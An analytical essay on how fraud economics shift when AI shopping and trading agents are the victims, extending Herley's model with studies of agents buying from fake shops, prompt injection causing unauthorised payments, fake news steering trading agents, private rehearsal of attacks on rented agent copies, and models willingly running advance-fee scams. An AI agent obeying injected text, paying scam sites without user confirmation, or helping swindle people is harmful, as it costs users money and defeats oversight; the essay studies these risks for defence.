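# How the economics of fraud change when the victim is an AI agent

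## What makes a fraud profitable, and what an agent changes

Fraud is taking money or goods by deception, and like any business it has costs, customers and margins. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act for someone, for example by browsing, buying, paying, trading shares or replying to customers. Once people hand these tasks to agents, a fraudster can get their money by deceiving an agent that can use their card, without having to deceive them.

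*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that online fraud cost people $442 billion in a single year, with shopping scams the most common type. Agents can have added very little to that total, because they still do very little of the buying. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts their share of that day's orders at about one in 6,150. An Accenture executive cited in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave a looser figure, under 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and thought it could reach 10% a year later. One reason the share is so low is that many people don't trust AI to buy things for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. The economics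 of defrauding agents is therefore mostly a question of what will happen as agents do more of the buying.

### One fake shop, two customers

In 2026, the top sponsored result of a Google search for a television on wheels was an advertisement for one at A$124.25. It led to a shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI, where the price had dropped to $86.53. The page had counters suggesting that stock was running out and four badges endorsing the shop, none of them issued by a real organisation. The real ALDI doesn't sell this television. Wu and colleagues documented the case as an example of what agents will meet on the open web.

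Suppose a person falls for it. She types in her card number, and the payment goes from her bank to an account the fraudster controls. The fraudster then has to move the money where no bank can recover it before she notices that no television is coming and disputes the charge. Whether she, her bank or someone else bears the loss depends on how she paid and how quickly she complained. The fraudster must use the $86.53 to cover the advertisement, part of the cost of building the shop and, presumably, the cost of attracting other visitors who clicked, looked around and left.

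Now suppose she asks an agent to find and buy the set. The agent sees the same pages. Guardio, a company that sells protection against scams, reports a similar test in *Scamlexity*. It built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet found the watch, put it in the basket and filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, without asking for confirmation. In others it refused, or stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout. By Guardio's account, Comet was then the only public browser that could carry out such a task alone. The test shows that this can happen but not how often, because Guardio gives no count of each outcome.

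Whether the fraud deceives a shopper or her agent, the money leaves the same card for the same account, and the fraudster has to collect it before the payment is disputed. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports a warning from a group of global banks that buying agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. But the most important difference here is in who or what judges the shop. A shopper makes her own judgement, and her neighbour might be suspicious of the same shop, whereas an agent's judgement comes from a model that is shopping for many other people at the same time. How many people share one model is uncertain, but the market looks concentrated. Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026), a trade newsletter and not a strong source, cites data from the fraud-prevention firm Forter in which Meta's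 Muse placed 53% of all orders by AI agents.

### Herley's model of the fraudster's decision

To see why shared judgement might matter, we first need to know what limits fraud without it. The standard account is Cormac Herley's 2012 paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, which treats fraud as a problem also found in medicine and radar, that of telling the few cases that matter from the many that do not when mistakes cost money.

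Take a population of N targets, of whom M are viable, meaning that they yield money to the fraudster if attacked. The victim density is the share of viable targets, d = M/N. Attacking a viable target brings a net gain of G. Attacking any other target, which is a false positive for the fraudster, costs C and brings nothing. Under Herley's strict definition, being rich is not enough to make a target viable. A thief who captures somebody's banking password but cannot move the money out irreversibly has failed, and still bears the cost of the attack. The definition of viability therefore includes cash-out, which means turning a successful deception into money that the fraudster can keep.

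The fraudster need not attack everyone. Write tp for the share of viable targets that the fraudster attacks, and fp for the share of non-viable targets. The number of paying victims is then d · tp · N, each worth G, and the number of wasted attempts is (1 − d) · fp · N, each costing C. The expected return is the difference:

E(R) = (d · tp · G − (1 − d) · fp · C) · N

The simplest strategy is to attack everybody, which makes tp and fp both equal to 1. The return is then (d · G − (1 − d) · C) · N, and it is positive when d · G is greater than (1 − d) · C. Moving the terms in d to one side gives d · (G + C) > C, and so

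d > C / (G + C)

G is what remains after subtracting the cost of the attack, C, so G + C is the gross take from one victim. Indiscriminate fraud is profitable when the viable share of the population exceeds the cost of one attempt divided by the gross take from one victim.

In Herley's example, 1% of people are viable. The condition becomes 0.01 · G > 0.99 · C, so the net gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. If each attempt takes $20 of effort, a fraudster who works through 10,000 people spends $198,000 on the 9,900 who will never pay. To break even, he has to net $1,980 from each of the other 100, which few small frauds can do.

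The way out is to be choosy. Some people look like better prospects than others, and a fraudster who can rank them, even roughly, can work down from the top of the list and stop where the next batch of false positives would eat up the gain from the next few victims. Herley put numbers on this for a fraudster who, shown one viable and one non-viable target, picks out the viable one nine times in ten. Let G be nine times C. If a tenth of the population is viable, attacking everybody exactly breaks even, whereas the best selection takes in 81.8% of the viable targets and 18.2% of the rest, and by his formula earns about 0.57 · C per head of population. Now let the density fall to one in a hundred, with nothing else altered. Attacking everybody loses 0.9 · C per head. The best selection shrinks to 34% of the viable targets and 1.3% of the others, and it earns less than 0.02 · C per head. A tenfold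 fall in density has cut the profit about thirtyfold, and two thirds of the people who would have paid never hear from the fraudster. (The absurdity of the "Nigerian" emails, on Herley's account, is a cheap way of making this selection.)

All this follows from C being above zero. When C is close to zero, as in bulk email, the second term of the formula almost disappears. The return is then roughly d · tp · G · N, which only grows as the fraudster attacks more people, and the break-even density C / (G + C) is also close to zero. A wasted attempt costs almost nothing, while a missed victim is lost income, so the fraudster has little reason to hold back or choose targets carefully.

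Herley argues that online attacks are seldom free at every stage. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but somebody has to keep up a correspondence with everyone who answers. Criminals can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage mules, the people through whom the money passes. C therefore has to include everything the fraudster does for one target, down to the last transfer. The model assumes a single fraudster who has no rivals, knows d, G and C, and runs no risk of arrest. All three assumptions make fraud look more profitable than it is. Herley acknowledges this for the first two, but thought the third was close to the truth for internet crime.

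### Automating the fraudster and automating the victim

Since language models arrived, this model has changed in two ways that public discussion conflates. Software can do the fraudster's work, which lowers C. It can also take the victim's place, which changes who or what makes up the population of N targets, and hence d.

Most writing about AI and scams concerns the fraudster's side. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, started from Herley's argument and observed that the labour of talking respondents into sending money limits human scammers far more than any shortage of respondents does. A language model can do this work, which otherwise takes many people. UN investigators, cited by Squire (2026) in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams from compounds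 in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

Squire tested whether current models would take over such work. She had ten of them play a seller who offers free garden furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Of 1,200 simulated conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying. The computing for both sides of all 1,200 cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. Under Herley's rule, with a cost of about 1.5 cents per conversation and a gross take of $70, the scam breaks even if one person in roughly 4,700 is viable. If a human scammer spent $20 worth of time on each conversation, 29% of people would have to be viable. The true saving must be smaller, because Squire left out the cost of setting up accounts and listings and of collecting real payments. Even so, C very likely drops a long way.

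Other parts of the work have also become cheaper. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports a phishing experiment with 101 participants. 54% clicked the link in a personalised email when a human expert had written it, and the same share clicked when software had done everything, compared with 12% in the control group. Fake shops are quicker to build, too. Charles Henderson, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in the University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*, calls the result "the same scam", only cheaper to run on a broader scale.

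None of these cases has an agent as its intended victim. Squire's study is the most likely to mislead on this point because a model played the buyer as well as the seller, but the buyer stood in for a person. Squire had instructed it to want the furniture and to pay for delivery once certain conditions were met. The 61% therefore measures how willing models are to swindle, and it should not be used to estimate how easily agents are swindled.

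From here on, the subject is automation of the victim, which can happen whether or not the fraudster's work is also automated. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) describes both happening together, with scammers using AI to copy real shops and shopping agents often unable to tell the copies from the originals. The fraudster gains by building the shop cheaply and by facing a customer that is easier to deceive, though only the second gain is new with agents.

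Gullibility varies from person to person, so finding out that one person will pay reveals little about the next. This creates a problem for Herley's fraudster. When victims are rare, fraud pays only if the fraudster chooses them very accurately, but learning to do that requires studying many past victims. Agents may ease this problem. A fraudster can open an account with the same agent that the victims use and, as Guardio warns, practise on it in private until something works. A deception that fools that copy has a fair chance of fooling the others. Success is not certain, because copies of one model are more alike in their odds of falling for a deception than in their individual decisions. Comet, for example, bought from the fake Walmart in some runs and refused in others.

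The other new element is a fixed cost, F, which Herley's formula leaves out. F is what the fraudster spends once to find a deception that works, however many victims follow. In frauds against people, F is often modest because the stories are old and most of the expense is in telling them to one person after another. In frauds against agents, F could be the larger expense. Finding a page that works on agents may be slow and expensive, but once it is online, each extra agent that reads it may cost the fraudster nothing. The fraudster then has to recover F from the agents that encounter the deception before someone blocks it.

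### Three ways of deceiving an agent

The size of F depends on the kind of deception. An agent can fall for an ordinary scam built for people, like the fake ALDI shop. Human customers have already covered the cost of that shop, so any agent that buys from it brings in extra revenue. The agent doesn't have to malfunction in any obvious way. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam websites in working order and gave agents everyday tasks on them. One agent, carrying out a user's request to book a rental, noticed that the site wanted a $150 deposit sent to a private individual. It questioned this but paid, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Across the six models tested, agents went through with between 11% and 35% of such scams, so the typical rate is open to debate.

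Prompt injection is an attack with no real counterpart among people. An attacker places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent wrongly obeys it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one body of text, and cannot fully separate what it should do from what it should merely know. A human visitor may never see the injected text. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records two live campaigns, both documented by the security firm Zscaler, in which hidden instructions led agents to make unauthorised payments and to trust fake sites. The entry reports financial losses, though its summary is machine-written. Because prompt injection does nothing to people, fraudsters must recover the cost of developing it from agents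 alone.

The remaining kind is information injection, in which an agent accepts false content as evidence, with no instruction hidden in it. Wang and Saxena (2026) coined the term in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, which studies agents that trade shares on the news. Their attacker can only post in public. A trading agent's job is to treat news as evidence and act on it, so an agent that trades on a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest is still following its instructions. This seems to be why, in tests on a simple agent built around GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, false news changed the trading decision in 62% of trials and prompt injection in only 14%. Nobody has to send the fraudster a payment either, because someone who already holds a position in the share profits when the agents move its price.

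Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, had drawn the same distinction under another name, using two imaginary airline-ticket sellers. One seller's page includes an instruction to the agent to disregard cheaper competitors, while the other seller promises to refund most of the fare a few days later. The instruction does not belong on a sales page, and a filter trained to recognise commands might catch it. The refund promise is only a statement, which an honest seller could also make, so the agent can find out whether it is a lie only by checking it against something outside the page. Defences against prompt injection therefore do little against information injection.

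The border with ordinary scams is less clear. A fake shop's invented reviews are also false evidence, and people believed false news long before agents did. Wang and Saxena recall that in 2013 hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. For economic purposes, the most useful distinction is whom the fraudster meant to deceive. A fraud aimed at people has to be profitable without any agents it also happens to deceive, while the profit from a fraud aimed at agents depends on how many of them the same falsehood reaches and influences.

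### Three views of what follows

Some expect fraud to become far more profitable soon. Guardio argues that scammers who once had to trick millions of people now need to break only one model. Herley's finding that a fraudster does worse when vulnerable targets are split among many different weaknesses also supports this view, since agents as a group appear to have fewer distinct weaknesses than people and to share more of them. Sceptics answer that fraudsters must still find an attack that works, keep it working, and get the money out through banks that can refuse or reverse a payment. Others think that the similarity between agents favours the defender, who can repair every copy of a model at once. Wu and colleagues give this view some support, having found that adding one sentence of warning to the user's request cut deception by 24 percentage points across three models, though the agents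 completed slightly fewer purchases on honest sites.

These views differ more over quantities than over principle. They differ on how often agents fall for fraud and whether many fall for it at the same time. They also differ on how much it costs to find a deception that works, and whether it will work on other models before somebody blocks it. The remaining questions are whether fraudsters who can choose between agents and people will target agents, how much of an agent's payment the fraudster keeps, and who bears the loss.

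## The view that shared weaknesses multiply the fraudster's profit

People who expect agents to make fraud far more profitable can draw on a result in Herley's 2012 paper, which is not about AI. Herley compared one large pool of viable victims with the same number of victims divided among several smaller pools, each of which falls for a different fraud. The only effect of the division is that each fraud can work on fewer people. Victims are as easy to deceive as before, and the gain from a success and the cost of a failure stay the same.

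In Herley's example, 1% of the population is viable, and the most profitable strategy reaches 34% of the viable victims when they all belong to one pool. That share falls to 21.3% with two pools and to 1.96% with 20, about a seventeenth of the original.

The reason lies in where the fraudster stops working down his list of prospects. At the most profitable stopping point, the share of viable targets he has reached is rising faster than the share of non-viable ones, by a factor of

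(1 − d)/d · C/G

With a density of one in a hundred and a gain of nine times the cost, the factor is 99/9, or 11. With a twentieth of that density, it is about 220. Only a handful of names at the top of the list are promising enough to meet it, so everyone else is safe, including nearly all the people who would have paid. Based on Herley's curve, profit falls to roughly one twenty-fifth of its earlier level, a steeper drop than in the number of victims. Herley also considers an extreme case, with 10,000 different frauds that each work on one person in 10,000. Everybody is vulnerable to something, yet with a gain of 20 times the cost, fewer than 1% of people become victims.

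Agents may undo this division. A fraudster needs one story for a shopper who can't resist a bargain and another for a shopper who trusts anything that looks like an invoice. If both shop through agents that run the same model, a deception that works on the model has a fair chance of getting money from both. Merging the twenty pools into one raises the share of viable victims worth attacking from 1.96% back to 34%. The pools are unlikely to merge completely in practice, because viability also depends on whether the fraudster can take the money irreversibly, and the shoppers still have different banks and spending limits. The 17-fold increase comes from one example and is not a forecast, but it shows how much protection people get from being gullible in different ways.

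### Monoculture, from Windows to language models

Herley presented this result as a formal version of an older argument about software. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. If most computers run the same system, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against most of them. Such a population is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a security consultancy after the report came out. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to add some diversity and make the system more resistant to viruses and worms.

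Microsoft's remedy made copies of its software differ from one another without reducing the company's market share. Agents already differ a little from run to run, as Comet did in Guardio's test, but this variation gives weaker protection. Scrambled code can force an attacker to do fresh work for each machine, whereas an agent that refuses at random only lowers the attacker's success rate. The fraudster still needs just one page, and an agent that refuses to buy on one run may buy on a later one.

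*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 80% of the market for the models that agents run on, so a flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on it. It also reports that most developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline but probably does little against fraud, because a deceived agent keeps working normally and nothing triggers the switch.

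Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, 12 of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Even agents that run on different models may share some weaknesses. The same review cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models developed separately may share vulnerabilities. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, by Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), found that after a group of models had all trained on one teacher model's outputs, fewer distinct attacks were enough to compromise the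 group.

### When a failed attempt costs almost nothing

Herley's diversity result depends on C, the cost of a failed attempt, being above zero. When failures are free, the fraudster attacks everybody in every pool, and 20 small pools give him as many victims as one large pool would. Failures are nearly free in bulk email, and also for a fake shop that agents find by themselves.

This removes the factor of 17 in just the case that worries people most. What a shared weakness offers the fraudster here is a chance to spread the fixed cost, F, over more victims. A simple model, made up for illustration, shows how much that is worth. Let r be the reach, the number of agents that meet a deception before someone blocks it or it stops working. A share s of them do what the fraudster wants, and each success leaves him with g after cash-out. Reaching an agent costs him c, whether or not the deception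 works. Then

profit = r(s · g − c) − F

The term in brackets is what an average agent is worth to him. If it is negative, greater reach only adds to his losses. If it is positive, he breaks even at

r = F / (s · g − c)

The condition that s · g exceed c is Herley's break-even rule with the success rate in place of the density and g as the gross take, but the fixed cost is new.

Suppose that a fraudster spends $5,000 to find a deception that works on one agent in five, that each success leaves him $40, and that reaching an agent costs 10 cents. The success rate is within the 11% to 35% that Wu and colleagues measured for ordinary scam sites, and $40 is a little under half the price of the television in the fake ALDI shop. The $5,000 and the 10 cents are guesses. The fraudster then makes an average of 0.2 × $40 − $0.10 = $7.90 per agent reached, and breaks even after about 633 agents. If the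 deception reaches 100,000 agents, he makes $785,000.

If the 100,000 agents are divided into 20 equal groups with different weaknesses, the fraudster has to spend $5,000 on each group. Each group of 5,000 agents brings in $39,500, which leaves $34,500, so the 20 together yield $690,000. This division lowers his profit by an eighth but doesn't reduce the number of victims, whereas the same number of pools in Herley's example cut the number of victims to a seventeenth. With 200 groups of 500 agents, each group would bring in only $3,950, less than it costs to break, so he would leave all of them alone. Up to around 158 groups, each additional group only lowers his profit by another $5,000. Beyond that, no group is profitable to attack, so all the agents are protected.

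The size of F decides where that point lies. With the other figures unchanged, the fraudster's profit from 100,000 agents is as follows.

| Cost of finding each deception | One shared weakness | 20 groups | 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $789,500 | $780,000 | $690,000 |
| $5,000 | $785,000 | $690,000 | nothing |
| $50,000 | $740,000 | nothing | nothing |

If a working deception costs $50,000, 20 different models are enough to make the fraud unprofitable, but if it costs $500, even 200 models barely reduce the profit. The modest diversity that a market with a few large providers could plausibly offer therefore protects little when F is small. Assuming equal groups also overstates the protection. If one model serves half of the 100,000 agents and 199 small ones share the rest, the fraudster can ignore the small ones and still make $390,000 from the large one. Such a market is easier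 to imagine than one with 200 equal rivals, given Forter's figures, in which a single product placed 53% of all orders by agents.

The weakest assumption is that the fraudster can reach 100,000 agents. A provider can end a deception everywhere at once by repairing its model, and the fraudster loses money if this happens before the deception reaches the 633rd agent.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, derive a similar threshold in a different way. Their attacker chooses between an AI model that many institutions share and softer targets around it. The gain from attacking the shared model grows with the number of agents that depend on it, but the cost does not, so above some number of agents it becomes the better target. Stronger defences and a greater risk of being traced raise that number. The study is preliminary and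 its figures are illustrative. Its threshold may also apply less to fraud, because Nagaraj and Lee expect attackers who want money to spread their attacks over soft targets, and think the shared model more attractive to states and saboteurs. They reason that an attack on something so important invites investigation and retaliation. But a fake shop that happens to fool many agents would probably attract less attention than a break-in at the company that runs the model, so this deterrent seems weaker for the frauds considered here.

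### The same average loss with a different spread

The discussion so far has assumed that the fraudster knows his deception works. Suppose instead that he has a new deception and doesn't know whether it will work. There are a million agents, the deception has a 1% chance of fooling each of them, and each agent it fools costs its user $40.

If the agents' weaknesses are independent, the deception fools about 10,000 of them. The standard deviation is about 100, so the number will almost always lie between 9,700 and 10,300, and the loss will be close to $400,000. If the agents share their weaknesses completely, the deception fools all of them or none. The users then have a 1% chance of losing $40 million and otherwise lose nothing. The average loss is $400,000 in both cases.

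These are very different risks for a bank or an insurer. Nagaraj and Lee express the difference through expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches the ordinary average if failures are independent, but stays above it if one event strikes every agent. In the example, the average loss is 40 cents per agent. The worst 5% of cases average about 41 cents per agent when weaknesses are independent and $8 when a weakness is fully shared. An insurer could set premiums with confidence for agents with independent weaknesses, but if it covered agents with a shared one, it might collect premiums for years and then go bankrupt after a single event.

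Real agents fall somewhere in between. Copies of the same model don't always make the same decision, so even a very good deception will usually fool only some of them.

The fraudster, on the other hand, gains nothing on average from the wider spread of outcomes unless he can find out in advance whether a deception will work. Reaching a million agents at 10 cents each costs him $100,000. If he keeps the full $40 from each success, he expects to make $300,000 per launch in either population, before the cost of inventing the deception. With shared weaknesses, though, he will usually lose his $100,000.

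### Rehearsing in private

Herley argues that a fraudster who targets people can learn how many are viable victims, and what they are worth, only through his own trial and error, since rivals have no reason to share their results. Each trial uses up a real prospect, and he can go broke before his results average out. Suppose that each attempt costs $20 and that one in a thousand succeeds. After 1,000 attempts, the fraudster has spent $20,000, and there is a 37% chance that he has not found a single victim. If he hasn't, he cannot tell whether he is unlucky or has a bad fraud. A fraudster who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success.

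A fraudster who targets AI agents can test his scam on a copy of the victim. He opens an account with the same service, gives the agent his own payment card, points it at his page, and watches what it does. If it refuses, he changes the page and tries again, and no potential victim sees the failed attempts. He can't do this with a human victim, because there is no copy of that person on which to test different stories.

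Rehearsing privately can save the fraudster a lot of money. In the population with fully shared weaknesses, a fraudster who launches blind needs about 100 launches, on average, to find a deception that works. That costs $10 million in outreach for one success worth $40 million, and there is again a 37% chance that 100 launches in a row will fail. A fraudster who first tests his deceptions on a rented copy of the agent pays for outreach only once. He saves $9.9 million on average, and the provider never sees 99 failed campaigns from which it could have learned. Rehearsal works only if the rented copy shares weaknesses with the copies he targets, so it would be useless in the population with independent weaknesses.

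Testing a page needn't take many trials, either. A page that works on one agent in five has just over a 1% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 runs are usually enough to tell a promising page from a useless one. Wang and Saxena paid about $0.0005 for each decision by their trading agent, so 20 runs at that price cost one cent. An agent that browses a shop and fills in a checkout form must cost more because it takes many steps, but the fraudster's own time is likely to be the larger expense. If one page in a hundred works, and making and testing each one costs $50 in time and computing, F is $5,000.

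A successful rehearsal on a rented copy doesn't guarantee that the fraud will work on the victims' agents. The copy runs the same model but may not have the same settings, memory of past purchases or user instructions. The provider may also update the model between the rehearsal and the launch. If the fraudster can't run the model on his own computers, he has to rehearse on the provider's, where someone may notice an account that keeps visiting the same unknown shop.

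### False news for trading agents

The experiment by Wang and Saxena comes closest to testing these economics, because its attacker publishes one item that any number of agents might read. Their main test agent read a day's market data and news for a stock, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much. The researchers added false items to the news and counted an attack as a success if the agent's action or quantity differed from its decision on the same day without them. To check for random variation, they also ran the agent 150 times with no false item, and its decision never changed.

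The full study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. The gap between false news (62%) and prompt injection (14%) is slightly exaggerated, because one of the four types of prompt injection tested was meant for agents with tools, which this agent lacked. Without that type, the figure for prompt injection is 16%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent switched to a different action, and in the rest it changed only the size of the order. Two of the false stories changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. The attacker could usually choose the direction of the trade too. In a separate set of tests built on realistic market events, 87% of the successful attacks produced the trade the false story was meant to cause.

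The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, so these rates may not hold for the best models. Wang and Saxena therefore tried five of the strongest attacks on other OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65% of cases, the larger GPT-4o in 44%, and GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, in 45%. The two stronger models were more robust, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. The researchers favour the plausible explanation that a better model is better at noticing when a claim contradicts other information it has. A well-made false report about a company, however, may contradict nothing the agent can see.

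They also tested whether the weakness is limited to one company's models. When they placed the false items among ordinary headlines with no label, all four models from three companies changed their decisions often, from 46% of trials for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The test used only three stocks and the 12 false items that had worked best on the original agent, so it measures how well the best attacks carry over, not how well an average one would, though a fraudster would also choose his best attacks. For this kind of deception, agents from the three providers seem to share much of the same weakness.

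Agents that shared a model were not equally vulnerable, however. One kind of false content changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold and 12% when it had been about to buy. Attacks succeeded 70% of the time on average against agents with an aggressive trading policy and 28% against those with a conservative one. A false story about one company worked only 7% of the time when it was reused unchanged on agents considering another. How agents worked together mattered even more. False news succeeded in 75% of runs against a single agent, but in 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator, which then advised the trader. When the analysts debated among themselves first, it succeeded in 74%.

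In Herley's terms, these agents still form several smaller pools. But Wang and Saxena put the cost of writing a false item at under one cent and the cost of posting it at next to nothing, with no added cost for each extra victim. A fraudster can therefore afford a separate story for every company and every type of agent, so the remaining diversity adds very little to his costs.

The income is much less certain than the cost. Each test agent had $20,000 to trade with, half of it borrowed, and a successful false item led it to place orders worth about $16,000. That money buys shares for the agent's owner, so none of it goes to the attacker. To profit, he has to trade ahead of the agents or take the other side of their orders. This requires capital, a brokerage account and speed, and the attacker in the study has none of these. For an attacker who has all three, Wang and Saxena estimate that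 the price movement each deceived agent causes in a thinly traded share would be worth $5 to $20. A thousand agents might be worth around $10,000. The companies in their trading simulation are larger and their share prices are harder to move, so an attacker would make less from them.

The victims also don't reliably lose money, because the attacker controlled their trades but not what the market did next. A single false item changed the agent's account by an average of only $30 to $125 over two months. When the researchers repeated the attack day after day in a rising market, agents pushed into buying finished an average of $1,309 ahead of where they would otherwise have been, mostly because of one stock. Agents pushed into selling finished $309 behind.

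The remaining variable is r, the number of agents reached. Wang and Saxena assume that thousands of agents read the same news under nearly identical policies, but they don't estimate how many would have to do so to make the attack worth the capital. Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts in 2026, and other brokers have followed, so r is probably growing. It will be hard to measure because owners of profitable trading agents have good reason to keep them private.

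## The view that fraud stays a hard business whoever the victim is

Wang and Saxena's attacker could deceive trading agents for less than a cent each but had no dependable way to make money from it. Sceptics expect most fraud against agents to have the same problem. Besides deceiving victims, a fraudster has to attract them, compete for them with other fraudsters and move the money out of reach. Sceptics see little reason why these tasks would be easier when the victim is software.

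The sceptics can draw on unusually good records. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers measured the trade in drugs advertised by spam, partly from the sellers' own financial records, and more recent work covers the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. All the victims and customers in these studies were people, and the drug trade was not strictly fraud, because most orders arrived. But a fake shop, like a drug spammer, needs visitors, a website and a way to take payment.

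### 350 million emails, 28 sales

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran eight of the machines that passed instructions around the network, and changed the links in the emails so that anyone who clicked landed on a copy of the advertised pharmacy that the researchers had built. The copy worked up to the checkout button, which returned an error.

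Over 26 days, the network had instructions to send 347.6 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, and spam filters then caught many of those. The site had 10,522 visits, and 28 of them led to an attempted purchase, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Those purchases would have totaled $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which would put the whole campaign's sales at around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their rates to other campaigns. With so few attempted purchases, chance could have moved the total by a third in either direction, and they couldn't confirm that all 28 customers would have paid.

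Sending the emails at the market price of the time, a little under $80 per million, would have cost more than $25,000. An advertiser who kept half of the sales would have collected $1,366. Storm's operators probably avoided this bill by using their own network, and the researchers guessed that its main cost was the pay of two or three good programmers. Sceptics can cite the study as evidence of how rarely people fall for anything. It supports the previous section's fixed-cost model equally well, because a business with mostly fixed costs can apparently survive on one sale per 12 million emails if it reaches enough people.

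Agents could change this part of the business greatly. The pharmacy needed 376 visits for each attempted purchase, whereas the agents that Wu and colleagues tested went through with 11% to 35% of scams. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since every test agent had a task that took it to the scam site, while many of the pharmacy's visitors were probably just curious. Still, the pharmacy lost nearly all its visitors because they didn't want to buy, and an agent usually arrives at a shop because its user has told it to buy something.

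These figures also give a rough price for a visitor. Each visit to the pharmacy brought in 26 cents of sales. Drug sellers typically paid their advertisers 30% to 40% of sales, so an advertiser earned about 8 to 10 cents per visit, close to the guess of 10 cents per agent in the previous section's example. At 10 cents per visit, a fraudster spends about $38 on advertising for each customer if he needs 376 visits per sale, but only 50 cents if one agent in five pays.

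The fraudster may not keep the saving, because someone else often controls access to the agents, such as a search engine that sells the advertisement at the top of its results. In the earlier example, an average agent's visit is worth $8 to the fraudster before he pays to reach the agent. Once his rivals discover this, they will bid for the same visits. If the price rises to $4, his profit from 100,000 agents falls from $785,000 to $395,000, and the difference goes to whoever sells the traffic.

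### The accounts of a drug business

*PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) uses the internal records of three illicit drug-selling programmes to examine how much of each sale they kept, which is usually a matter of guesswork for illicit businesses. The programmes were GlavMed, its sister SpamIt and their rival RX-Promotion, and hackers broke into their systems and leaked the records during a feud between them. The records cover more than $185 million of sales. Each programme ran the shops, took the payments and arranged the shipping, and paid independent advertisers a commission for bringing in customers.

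The most detailed accounts are for RX-Promotion, which sold $7.8 million of drugs between March and September 2010.

| RX-Promotion, March to September 2010 | Share of sales |
|---|---|
| Commissions to advertisers | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
| Overheads, including staff, servers and fines | 12.8% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

According to chat logs from the operators of GlavMed and SpamIt, their own profit was between 10% and 20% of sales. That is a respectable margin for a shop, but the business had high costs. The operators spent more than twice as much on advertising as they kept in profit.

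A fake shop that ships nothing saves the 17.6% of sales that the drug sellers spent on drugs and shipping, which would roughly double the profit to 34% of sales. The saving is the same whether the shop deceives people or agents. But customers who receive nothing dispute the charge, a problem the drug sellers mostly avoided, and refunding about a third of them eliminates the profit. Somebody whose agent ordered a television will notice that it hasn't come just as surely as somebody who ordered it herself.

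Payment processors expect such disputes and protect themselves in advance. McCoy and colleagues report that processors commonly held back 10% of a drug seller's takings for up to 180 days, and that the operators of GlavMed and SpamIt planned for the possibility that they would never receive it. A processor would presumably hold back at least as much from a new shop with no history, if it accepted the shop at all.

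### Three banks and a shortage of mules

The main finding of *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, was that spammers depended on a small number of banks to process payments. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, traced the companies that supplied each site's domain name and server, and tried to buy the advertised goods. Banks authorised 76 of the 120 attempted purchases, and only 13 banks were involved. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam.

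Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One company had registered almost 40% of the domain names, but a spammer who lost a name could buy another for under a dollar. Replacing a bank was much harder. Opening a merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, took days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months and saw many sellers change banks, but they found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

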